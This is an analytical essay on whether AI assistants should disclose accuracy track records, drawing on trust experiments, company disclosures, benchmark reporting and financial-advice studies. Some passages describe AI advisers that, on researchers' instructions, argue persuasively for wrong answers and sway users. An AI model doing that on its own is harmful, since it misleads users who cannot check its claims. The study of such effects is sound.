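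Bookmakers' marketing also competes with the statement for customers' attention. Gainsbury and colleagues note that an active customer probably receives several marketing emails a week from each bookmaker he uses. A player in a simulated game sees no such offers. Repetition may also weaken the statement's effect. A customer who was shocked by his first statement may skim the fifteenth, and the Australian study examined customers at roughly that stage.

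Small effects are also hard to detect in real accounts, because some people gamble a hundred times as much as others. In a trial that compares the average spending of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of spending as a multiple of the average, and *d* is the proportional fall that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. If the standard deviation is twice the average, detecting a 3% fall takes about 70,000 people in each group.

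Suppose a bank sent a statement of gambling losses to a randomly chosen half of 10,000 customers. If their spending varied as much as in the example above, the trial could reliably detect only a fall of about 11% or more. Using each customer's earlier spending to predict their later spending would help, but even if the predictions explained three-quarters of the variation, the smallest reliably detectable fall would be about 6%.

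If the bank then found a fall of 3% that was not statistically significant, the true effect could be zero, but it could also be a 3% fall, which is about what one might expect if only a minority of customers responded.

A convincing trial would need far more customers than that. It could randomly assign them to receive their first statement either now or six months later. Researchers would then compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they opened the statement, and report both average and median spending. Australia could have done this in 2022 by introducing the statements in stages, but once every active customer received them, no untreated group was left to compare.

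An AI company that hasn't yet introduced a track record could still run such a trial, and with millions of users it could easily fill groups of 70,000. Total use would be a poor measure of success, so the company could give a random sample of users in each group questions with known answers. It could then check whether those who had received the record were better at accepting the assistant's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

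## Experiments that tell people how accurate an AI is

To help people learn how accurate an AI is, researchers have either told them its accuracy in advance or shown them the outcome after each decision. A track record combines the two by summarizing many past outcomes in one figure.

### Telling people a figure

In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found that people relied more on a model when told it was more accurate, but that the stated accuracy mattered less once they had seen the model perform. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) also interpret the later evidence as showing that the accuracy people observe often matters more than the accuracy they are told.

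Trusting one's own experience over a stated accuracy figure can be a mistake. Suppose a company states, based on thousands of questions, that its assistant is right 90% of the time, and a user has seen it get seven out of ten right. An assistant with 90% accuracy would get seven or fewer right in about 7% of runs of ten. If her questions resemble the company's, she should mostly keep believing the 90% figure. If they differ, for example because she asks about unusual appliances, her own ten cases may be the better guide.

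Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of telling people how accurate an AI was when they got no feedback during the task. They had 545 Americans read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed which contestant was the real one in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The guesses came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023 and since replaced. The researchers selected the guesses so that the AI was right on one, two or three of each participant's five transcripts, and told about half of the participants that number.

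| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy stated | Change in people's accuracy, hidden | Change in people's accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Without the figure, people switched about equally often whichever AI they had. They expected it to be right on about 60% of transcripts, so a stated 60% matched their expectations, while 20% or 40% was lower than they expected. Seeing the figure significantly reduced switching only when it was lower than expected. This is consistent with the idea that a record matters only when it contradicts what people already believe.

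The evidence that disclosure protected people's accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it reduced switching. With the worst AI, people got 26% of their final answers right if they hadn't seen the accuracy figure and 25% if they had. Bhattacharya and colleagues infer a benefit by comparing each group's final answers with its own first guesses, but the group without the figure happened to start about six points higher, so its accuracy dropped more.

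The figure was also easier to use than a real track record would be. It described the guesses on the screen, so anyone who read "20%" knew that four of the five were wrong. A user who reads that an assistant got 20% of last year's tax questions right still has to judge whether her next question is similar to those.

Participants made too little use of the best AI. They were right on about 37% of those transcripts by themselves, and would have scored 60% by always taking the AI's guess. People who knew the AI was right 60% of the time reached only 46%. On average they thought their own guesses had about a 60% chance of being right, which left them little reason to switch to the AI's.

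If people now expect far more of an AI than they did of GPT-4, telling them it is 60% accurate might put them off. Measuring expectations can also affect behavior. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked some extra participants to estimate the AI's accuracy before deciding, the question changed how often people with the worst AI switched. Researchers who ask users for an estimate before showing them a record therefore also need a group they don't ask.

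### Choosing between good and poor systems

People also have to choose which AI to consult, and some systems look better than they are. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied that choice in a small simulated market. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin lesion was malignant, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer each one themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They learned straight away whether the answer was right, and earned 10 pence if it was. The ten systems changed every round, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

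Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. (One passage in the paper describes the poor systems as wrong 15% of the time, but the payoffs fit the lower accuracy.) Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and the researchers didn't tell participants how many. They compared three levels of disclosure:

- With no disclosure, people saw only the systems' names.
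- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score for each system, of roughly 65% or 90%.
- With full disclosure, they saw the accuracy score and a rating of the data used to train the system. Together these identified every good system.

A third of the poor systems had a high accuracy score. These systems resemble a model that does well on a benchmark but badly on its users' questions.

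Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. Their figures imply the following accuracy for someone who delegates every decision and uses all the information on the screen.

| Poor systems | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | not tested |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | not tested |
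| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

A person who is right 55% of the time should delegate everything when three systems are poor. When six are poor, she should delegate only if she can see accuracy scores, and when nine are poor, only under full disclosure.

Participants delegated less when more of the systems were poor, but they adjusted much too little. In the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups combined, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Their estimates of how many systems were poor hardly improved over the 30 rounds.

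Accuracy scores made no significant difference to how much people delegated, but they did help people avoid the poor systems. With three poor systems, people who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. With six, they got 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was 0.3 and could have been due to chance. In that case, three of the four systems with high scores were poor, so even someone who read the scores carefully would usually have picked a poor one.

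A track record might likewise help the woman with the dishwasher choose between two assistants without changing how often she consults one. That would still be very useful if the assistants differed much in quality.

Most surprisingly, people in the full-disclosure group delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time and almost always chose it when they delegated. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than they would have by always delegating. At 30 coins per correct answer, that is about five answers out of 30.

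Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Five answers were worth about 50 pence, so a participant who enjoyed judging hotel reviews lost very little money by doing it himself. The group also had only 30 people, and nine of the ten systems they saw were poor, which may have made them wary of the tenth. The result is good evidence that people don't always make full use of an AI, even when they have full information about it. But the 57.7% figure is a poor guide to what people would do with one well-known assistant and a question that mattered to them.

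### One overall figure or a figure for each answer

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared an overall accuracy figure with more specific ones in *Beyond Predictions*. They asked 272 people to judge whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 from details such as age, job and education. Four of the five groups had help from an AI, which was right on 32 of the 40 questions. Everyone had ten practice questions first and learned the correct answer after each decision.

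| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answers | 79.0% |
| Its answers and a statement that it was right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its answers and its confidence in each one | 82.5% |
| Its answers, the 80% figure and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy hardly helped. People were right 78% of the time alone and the AI was right 80% of the time, so always following its advice would have gained them only two percentage points. To score above 80%, they had to know which of its answers to reject. Only the two groups with information about individual answers scored above 80% on average.

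However, the advantage of the specific figures is uncertain. People shown them scored significantly higher than people working without AI, but the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so they may have differed in other ways. The gap of two or three points between people shown the overall figure and people shown the specific ones could be due to chance.

Specific figures also did some harm. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes so that half came with a low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. People who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases rejected more of the mistakes with low figures than people who saw only the answers, but they also accepted more of those with high figures. Whether a real assistant should display such figures depends on how many of its mistakes would come with high ones.

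A company could instead describe the conditions in which its assistant tends to fail. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions after one of five introductions. One introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's answer. Only this introduction reliably brought people's ratings of individual assessments closer to the AI's actual performance. Participants rated only trust and accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether they would have made better decisions about when to follow the AI.

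The ratings also didn't get more accurate as people worked through the 15 cases. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they could judge the AI only by how plausible its assessments looked.

### Learning from outcomes

People may be able to tell that an assistant is unreliable by talking to it, even without being told the right answers. It may contradict itself, or get something wrong that they know well. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) expected this, and ran four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's past performance, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

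Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and said how confident they were. Half of the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Whatever its record, it agreed with the participant's original answer in two of those conversations and disagreed in the other two, so people couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

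| Experiment | People deciding | Outcome feedback | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

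In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied less on the AI that had always been wrong, but 61% still switched to its answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure people were. In the second experiment, nobody learned the correct answers, and the AI's record made no difference.

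The third experiment had 420 participants, of whom 203 talked to the AI. It was a harder test of the AI's influence because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer to it. The researchers also assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two experiments had taken place at different times. With feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded 67% of people and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that people had learned which kind of adviser they had.

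The 67% is the share of people who abandoned a correct answer on the AI's advice after it had given them four good recommendations. Among people who had the same AI but no feedback, the share was 38%. People who got feedback had learned to trust a good adviser, and on this question their trust misled them.

Their choice was still reasonable. In these experiments, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who are wrong that often when they feel sure have good reason to defer to an adviser that has just been right four times out of four. But with only four cases, the 95% interval for the adviser's true accuracy runs from 51% to 100%, by the Wilson method used earlier. A track record that included the number of cases and the interval would at least show people how little four successes prove.

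### Why people did not learn without feedback

People without feedback still resisted some of the false advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Yet those who had just heard four false arguments were as ready as anyone to believe the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was bad.

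If that is right, a track record could help even people who spot many of an assistant's mistakes, because it would confirm their suspicions. The woman with the dishwasher may have doubted three of her assistant's answers about tax without coming to doubt its tax advice in general.

Recognising mistakes depends on knowledge, though. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a person who was 90% confident in her answer was about 17 percentage points more likely to be won over to a true answer than to a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People usually consult an assistant about things they don't know, which is when they are least able to notice its mistakes.

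People who judged the adviser correctly didn't always act on that judgment. After the first experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in real life. The AI that had always been wrong scored only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of the people who talked to it had just taken its advice. Statements in the gambling games also improved players' knowledge more than they changed their bets.

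The AI's skill at arguing may have partly made up for its bad record. In the third experiment, the other 217 participants saw a one-line hint that gave an answer without any argument. With feedback, 25% of them switched after four correct hints and 6% after four wrong ones. By comparison, 21% switched after a conversation with the AI that had always been wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also tested the effect of arguments. They showed people AI answers to science and maths problems from an entrance exam, half of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The problems were too hard for most participants to check. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised the share of right answers that people accepted from 61% to 75%, and the share of wrong answers from 53% to 58%. People were better at telling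 right answers from wrong ones when the explanation argued both for and against the answer, accepting 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences are only suggestive. Still, a one-sided explanation placed beside an accuracy figure might undo some of the figure's effect.

People don't always learn much from feedback. Participants in the simulated market learned the result of all 30 decisions and still misjudged how many systems were poor. The systems changed every round, so participants could learn little about the next choice from one bad result. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people had a single adviser whose record was perfect, mixed or hopeless, which is much easier to learn. A real assistant, which is usually right and may fail mainly in a few subjects, is harder to judge.

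### Human advisers

The fourth experiment tested whether people treat an AI's record differently from a person's. Of its 386 participants, 123 acted as human advisers and 263 made the decisions. The instructions called both the humans and the AI "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to the AI recognised it as one. Everyone received feedback.

The AI was more persuasive from the first conversation, when it persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 50% for human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% after a perfect record, which was not a significant increase, and 55% after a mixed one. The record made little difference for human advisers, who persuaded 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one.

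This experiment doesn't show that people are generally more forgiving of humans than of machines, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who had to argue for an answer whether or not they understood it. Even when they were defending the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of the AI's. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Listeners who hear a correct answer supported by nonsense have good reason to give the adviser little credit for it. The experiment didn't test how people would respond to the record of a competent plumber or doctor.

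People began by trusting the AI a great deal, so a poor track record could lower their trust much more than a good one could raise it. Similarly, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that stated accuracy figures changed behaviour only when the AI was worse than people expected.

### How far five conversations can be generalised

All five conversations took place in one session, on questions that few people care about, and the researchers didn't pay participants for accuracy. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university. The fourth used American adults recruited online, but all of them received feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without feedback comes only from the students.

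The AI also behaved unusually, because the researchers instructed it to argue as persuasively as possible for the assigned answer. They used GPT-4.5 and, in the last experiment, GPT-5, both OpenAI models from 2025. A real assistant mostly makes mistakes by accident. It may then express doubt, or back down when the user objects, and either would help the user notice the mistake.

The feedback was also better than most people ever get, because it was immediate, came from a source nobody had reason to doubt, and showed plainly whether the adviser was right. Feedback on advice about a dishwasher can be nearly as good if a technician opens the machine the next day. Someone who gets advice about a loan is in a position much more like that of the participants who received no feedback.

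These limits make the exact percentages a poor guide to ordinary use. The finding that people don't learn how accurate an AI is without seeing outcomes is more convincing. It appeared in two experiments with different kinds of question, even though one AI was always right and the other always wrong, and the skin-lesion ratings also didn't improve with experience. If people can't tell those two AIs apart, they are unlikely to notice that an assistant's accuracy on tax has fallen from 80% to 70%. Months of use might give them other clues, such as advice that conflicts with what an accountant tells them, but more conversations alone may not help if they never follow up those clues.

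### Whether visible mistakes drive people away

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if it was more accurate than the human alternative. They called this algorithm aversion. One objection to honest track records is that they could have the same effect, leading users to go back to guesses that are worse than the assistant's advice.

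The newest evidence of people turning away from an AI comes from the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which one group talked to an AI with a mixed record. In first conversations, before they had seen any mistakes, 74% of the people in that group who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. After four conversations in which it had been wrong twice, 55% did. But people were right to rely on it less, because an adviser that is right half the time on questions with two answers is no better than a coin flip. Even then, the AI persuaded about as many people as the human advisers with perfect records did.

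When the AI was more useful, people tolerated its mistakes fairly well, and an honest accuracy figure well below 100% did not drive them away. In the income experiment, participants saw the AI get two of the ten practice questions wrong and then eight of the 40 that counted. Those who had read that it was right 80% of the time followed it significantly more than those who saw only its answers. In the game-show experiment, telling people that the AI was wrong on two out of five transcripts did not significantly reduce switching.

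People's expectations of an AI seem to matter more than its mistakes. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that a stated accuracy put people off when it was lower than they had assumed. Someone who assumes an assistant is nearly always right could therefore be disappointed by an honestly reported accuracy of 85%, even if that is much better than she could do alone.

The simulated market shows that people can underuse an accurate system, but visible mistakes don't look like the main cause. Across the whole experiment, people delegated more as they saw the results within each set of ten decisions. Mistakes may still have put off some people who had full disclosure. Someone who delegated 17 decisions to systems that are right 90% of the time had about an 83% chance of seeing at least one error. Erlei and colleagues don't report what people did immediately after an error, but another researcher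 could check using their published data.

Even a little unwarranted distrust could cancel the benefit of a good record. Suppose the woman asks 80 questions about repairs, on which the assistant is right 90% of the time and she is right 50% of the time. She also asks 20 about tax, on which it is right 50% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. If she always follows the assistant, she gets 82 answers right. If a record led her to use her own answers on tax, she would get 86. But if the record also made her distrust the assistant and use her own answers on ten repair questions, she would get four fewer right, for a total of 82 again.

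A company could reduce this risk by showing users their own accuracy beside the assistant's. An assistant that is wrong one time in ten looks bad by itself but much better next to users who are wrong half the time. The comparison might also have helped the game-show participants, who greatly overestimated their own accuracy.

### A personal record over months

None of these experiments gave people a regular summary of the advice they had received from their own assistant. Participants saw an accuracy figure on the screen shortly before they used it, or learned outcomes one at a time within a single session. The experiments therefore didn't test whether people would read an emailed summary or remember its figures weeks later. Most participants also dealt with only one kind of question, so they didn't have to apply last month's results on repairs and tax to a new question about health.

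It is unclear whether an occasional summary can replace feedback after each conversation. Jones and colleagues told people the correct answer either after every conversation or never. A simple extension would be to wait until the fourth conversation had ended and then show one line, such as "this adviser was right in none of your last four conversations". If that line protected people as well as feedback after every conversation did, a periodic record might make up for the fact that users rarely learn outcomes promptly. A longer trial could then email the summary and wait a month before the next question.

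## What AI companies disclose now and what honesty asks of an assistant

Today's assistants give users a general warning instead of a track record. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the footnote in every Gemini conversation, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", and Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes a similar notice from ChatGPT. The companies' help pages go a little further. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns that Claude's answers can look right and be badly mistaken, so users shouldn't treat it as their only source.

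OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical mistakes, such as invented quotations and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. It also warns that ChatGPT may sound confident when it is wrong. But it gives no error rate, and the warning would be equally true whether an assistant was wrong 1% or 40% of the time.

Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, part of a collection of design examples, presents Gemini's footnote as a way to "make clear how well the system can do what it can do". That is generous, since users learn from the footnote only that the system can fail. Microsoft adds that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that designers should test them with real users.

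The warnings may also stay the same as the assistants improve. In The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, says the company will tell users to double-check until ChatGPT is provably more reliable than human experts in every domain. ChatGPT could make 90% fewer mistakes and still carry the warning because it fell short of that standard in one field.

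### Scores at launch

Companies publish more figures when they release a model, but mostly for readers who already follow the field. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's scores as "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, so someone who uses a lower setting may get worse answers than the scores suggest. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's system card doesn't always explain the tests properly.

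Even a well-explained score can depend on choices that users probably wouldn't guess. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health answers for clinicians, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 out of 100 before any adjustment. Long answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points and its adjusted score was 64.7. OpenAI could honestly report either score. It also corrected its HealthBench figures 19 days after publishing the card, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly.

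A model can also give more right answers without becoming more reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower. Suppose the older model answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, got 15 wrong and declined 25, while the newer one got 64 right, got 20 wrong and declined 16. A company could truthfully advertise a rise from 60% to 64%, although right answers minus wrong ones fell from 45 to 44.

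Google publishes its model cards on a separate website. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon that the company updated in October 2026. The paragraph on known limitations in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* mentions hallucinations but not how common they are.

### Error rates on real conversations

OpenAI has sometimes measured errors on the questions people really ask. For GPT-5's system card, published in August 2025, it tested models with web search on prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* charts the results.

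| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, standard version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3, an earlier reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o, an earlier standard model | 12.9% | 20.6% |

This comes close to an error rate across all users, and it would have helped them to know that the reasoning version made major errors less than half as often as the standard one. But the figures pool every subject, so they don't show how well either version handled tax. A language model with web access did the grading, and people who checked a sample of claims agreed with it about 75% of the time.

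The Free Press Journal reports that GPT-5 gives incorrect responses about 10% of the time. That number probably comes from the 9.6% in the table, which is the share of individual claims that were wrong and covers only the standard version. That version's responses averaged 5.9 correct claims and therefore about 0.6 wrong ones. Only 11.6% of responses had a major error, so most of the wrong claims were minor or shared a response with other wrong claims.

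GPT-6 Astra's card, published a year later, is less informative about ordinary use because its section on hallucinations covers only conversations that users flagged. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors in these conversations than its predecessor.

Relative figures have a similar weakness. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. That could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model for pension advice needs to know the actual rate.

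### Financial advice in the headlines

If a company doesn't publish an accuracy figure, users may rely on one from the news. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that leading models made mistakes on 57% of financial questions. Saturn, which ran the test, is a British firm that supplies AI to more than 750 financial advice firms, so it has some interest in showing that consumer chatbots do badly. It asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, and left one retired model out of the headline figure.

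Saturn used a hard test, passing an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. A model that gets each required item right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass a question with eight items only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. The average pass rate in Saturn was also 43%.

Most of the failures were omissions. Saturn classed 37.1% of failures as generally incomplete and another 18.4% as missing a required figure, limit or deadline. If each failed answer has one label, about 32% of all answers failed because they left something out and about 25% failed for other reasons. Invented rules account for 6.1% of failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers. "Wrong most of the time" is therefore a poor summary, although leaving out a tax deadline, for example, can be expensive for the user.

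Failure rates also varied widely around the 57% average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time, while the same company's free Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82%. Across all models, the failure rate was 46% on the easiest questions and 88% on the hardest. A user who asks a paid model simple questions would therefore learn little from the average.

Other research, which measured something different, had more favorable results. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to AI models, including GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to each person who followed the advice for life. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports that the study had 1,000 participants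 and that following the advice would have left them with more savings overall.

The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. After a job loss, the AI recommended spending cuts that the researchers considered too harsh and didn't suggest using emergency savings. It also let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them, according to MIT Sloan. The simulation measures the likely consequences of advice, which is closer to what users care about than a checklist, but it doesn't produce an error rate.

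Choukhmane and colleagues also show why the wording of questions matters. The AI recommended different stock allocations to men and women, and two-thirds of that gap arose because they wrote different requests. The rest appeared when the researchers changed only the gender label on identical requests. A benchmark with a fixed list of questions would have missed the larger part of the gap. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* also describes advice that varied with the gender and race of the person asking, though the researchers note that the advice wasn't necessarily incorrect.

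A third widely quoted figure comes from a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a platform for professional services. 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The finance professor Pawan Jain cites the survey in Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*. The figure leaves out any gains, and sound advice can lose money when markets fall. But as Jain points out, people could report only the losses they had noticed.

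The consumer group Which? put 15 common questions to five free AI tools and scored each answer out of 100, with 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. An answer with no marks for accuracy could still score 80. None of these studies estimates how often AI assistants answer ordinary users' financial questions wrongly, and only the companies have the conversations needed to find out.

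### Reporting back on earlier advice

Michigan Public describes an IT manager in Ohio, David Kendrick, who asked ChatGPT whether to use a pay rise to reduce his debt or to save more in a Roth IRA, a tax-favoured retirement account. ChatGPT suggested the Roth, and he took the advice. An assistant that remembered this conversation and could see his accounts could later tell him how the choice had turned out, but no major assistant appears to do this. Kendrick gives ChatGPT copies of his financial records but no direct access to his accounts.

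His question would be unusually easy to follow up, because the interest rate on the debt determines most of what would have happened had he chosen differently. Suppose he put $5,000 into the Roth instead of paying off a credit line at 8%. After a year the debt would have cost him $400 in interest, so, leaving tax aside, the Roth needed to gain more than that for the advice to have been the better choice. The assistant could report this comparison and explain that one year is too short to judge a retirement decision.

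### Zillow's table of errors

A company can publish the errors of its automated estimates, as the property website Zillow does. Its "Zestimate" values about 100 million American homes, and when one sells, Zillow compares the estimate with the sale price. It reports a median error of around 2% for homes that were on the market and around 7% for homes that weren't. A table gives the median error by state and metropolitan area, along with the share of estimates within 5%, 10% and 20% of the sale price.

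The median error for unlisted homes, 7%, is $28,000 on a $400,000 house, and half of the estimates miss by more than that. This should discourage owners from setting a price from the website alone. The much lower error for listed homes is less impressive than it looks, because Zillow's model can use the asking price, which the seller's agent has usually researched.

The table doesn't show whether Zillow tends to guess too high or too low. It also can't cover homes that never sell, which may be the unusual ones that are hardest to value. Zillow adds a likely price range for each home, which is roughly like an assistant stating its confidence in one answer.

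A good record at one task may also be weak evidence of skill at another. In 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate, its estimate of a home's value, as its opening cash offer for some of the homes it bought to resell. Later that year it closed the home-buying business, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in a single quarter. Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices several months ahead. Its table of errors had covered only estimates of current value. An assistant with an excellent record of explaining how pensions work could likewise give poor advice on when to claim one.

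Zillow can check its home price estimates more easily than an AI company can check its advice, because a house sale produces a public price and most advice produces no comparable record. But Zillow has published its errors for years and people still look up their homes, which suggests that customers can cope with an honest error rate.

### The EU's accuracy rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate each system is and how they measured this. High-risk systems include those that decide who gets credit, set prices for life and health insurance, or screen job applicants, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

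Those instructions are for the business that deploys the system. A bank would learn how accurate its credit-scoring software is, but an applicant the bank turned down might not. A general assistant that advises somebody which loan to take isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so its maker doesn't have to make such a declaration.

The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, mainly to document their models and inform businesses that build on them. The Act also requires companies to make clear when people are talking to an AI, but none of these rules would give the woman with the dishwasher an accuracy figure.

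### What the companies' own rules imply

Two of the largest AI companies have written down how honest their models should be. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, warns against "lying by omission", which it describes as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. It asks the model to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. It also ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and ranks a confident wrong answer lowest.

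In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be "calibrated" and to share relevant information by default, unless other considerations outweigh doing so. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, the company tests whether Claude is calibrated, meaning that it expresses "appropriate uncertainty" and doesn't guess when its confidence is low. It also tests whether Claude's framing creates false impressions.

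Forethought proposes that when a user faces an important decision, the assistant should probably mention anything that a person with integrity would feel they really ought to mention, even if the user didn't ask about it. How readily it speaks up should depend on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be, and it should say openly that it is raising a separate point. Forethought's examples include a chief executive deciding whether to pause AI development. They don't include the assistant's own accuracy, but the rule extends naturally to it. An honest accountant who got a third of last year's questions on foreign pensions wrong would surely mention this before answering another.

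All of these rules forbid an assistant to misstate its record. They also imply that it should answer truthfully when a user asks how often it is right, even if it has to say that it doesn't know. Whether it should volunteer a record is less clear and depends on the stakes. A user doesn't need an error rate with a film recommendation, but someone about to move her retirement savings might well decide differently if she knew that the assistant failed on two-thirds of complicated cases. OpenAI's test for expressing uncertainty is whether the uncertainty should affect what the user does.

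All three documents, however, govern only what the model says, and a model can't withhold a figure that nobody gave it. If OpenAI measured ChatGPT's accuracy on tax questions but didn't give the model the result, ChatGPT could follow every rule on honesty and its users still wouldn't know how accurate it was. Any duty to measure or publish the record therefore has to fall on the company.

### Must surgeons tell patients their own results?

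Medical ethicists have argued over a similar duty for decades. In 2004 the philosophers Steve Clarke and Justin Oakley argued that informed consent requires surgeons to disclose their own performance, because patients are entitled to know the material risks of an operation and those risks depend partly on who operates. A patient who hears only the national average may not know the risk she is taking.

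Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* in 1996. A surgeon had told a patient that her brain operation carried a 2% risk of death or serious harm, and the operation left her largely paralysed. Experts testified that the risk was about 15% even with the best surgeons and between 20% and 30% with a surgeon of his limited experience. The court held that the jury could hear this evidence in deciding whether he had properly informed her.

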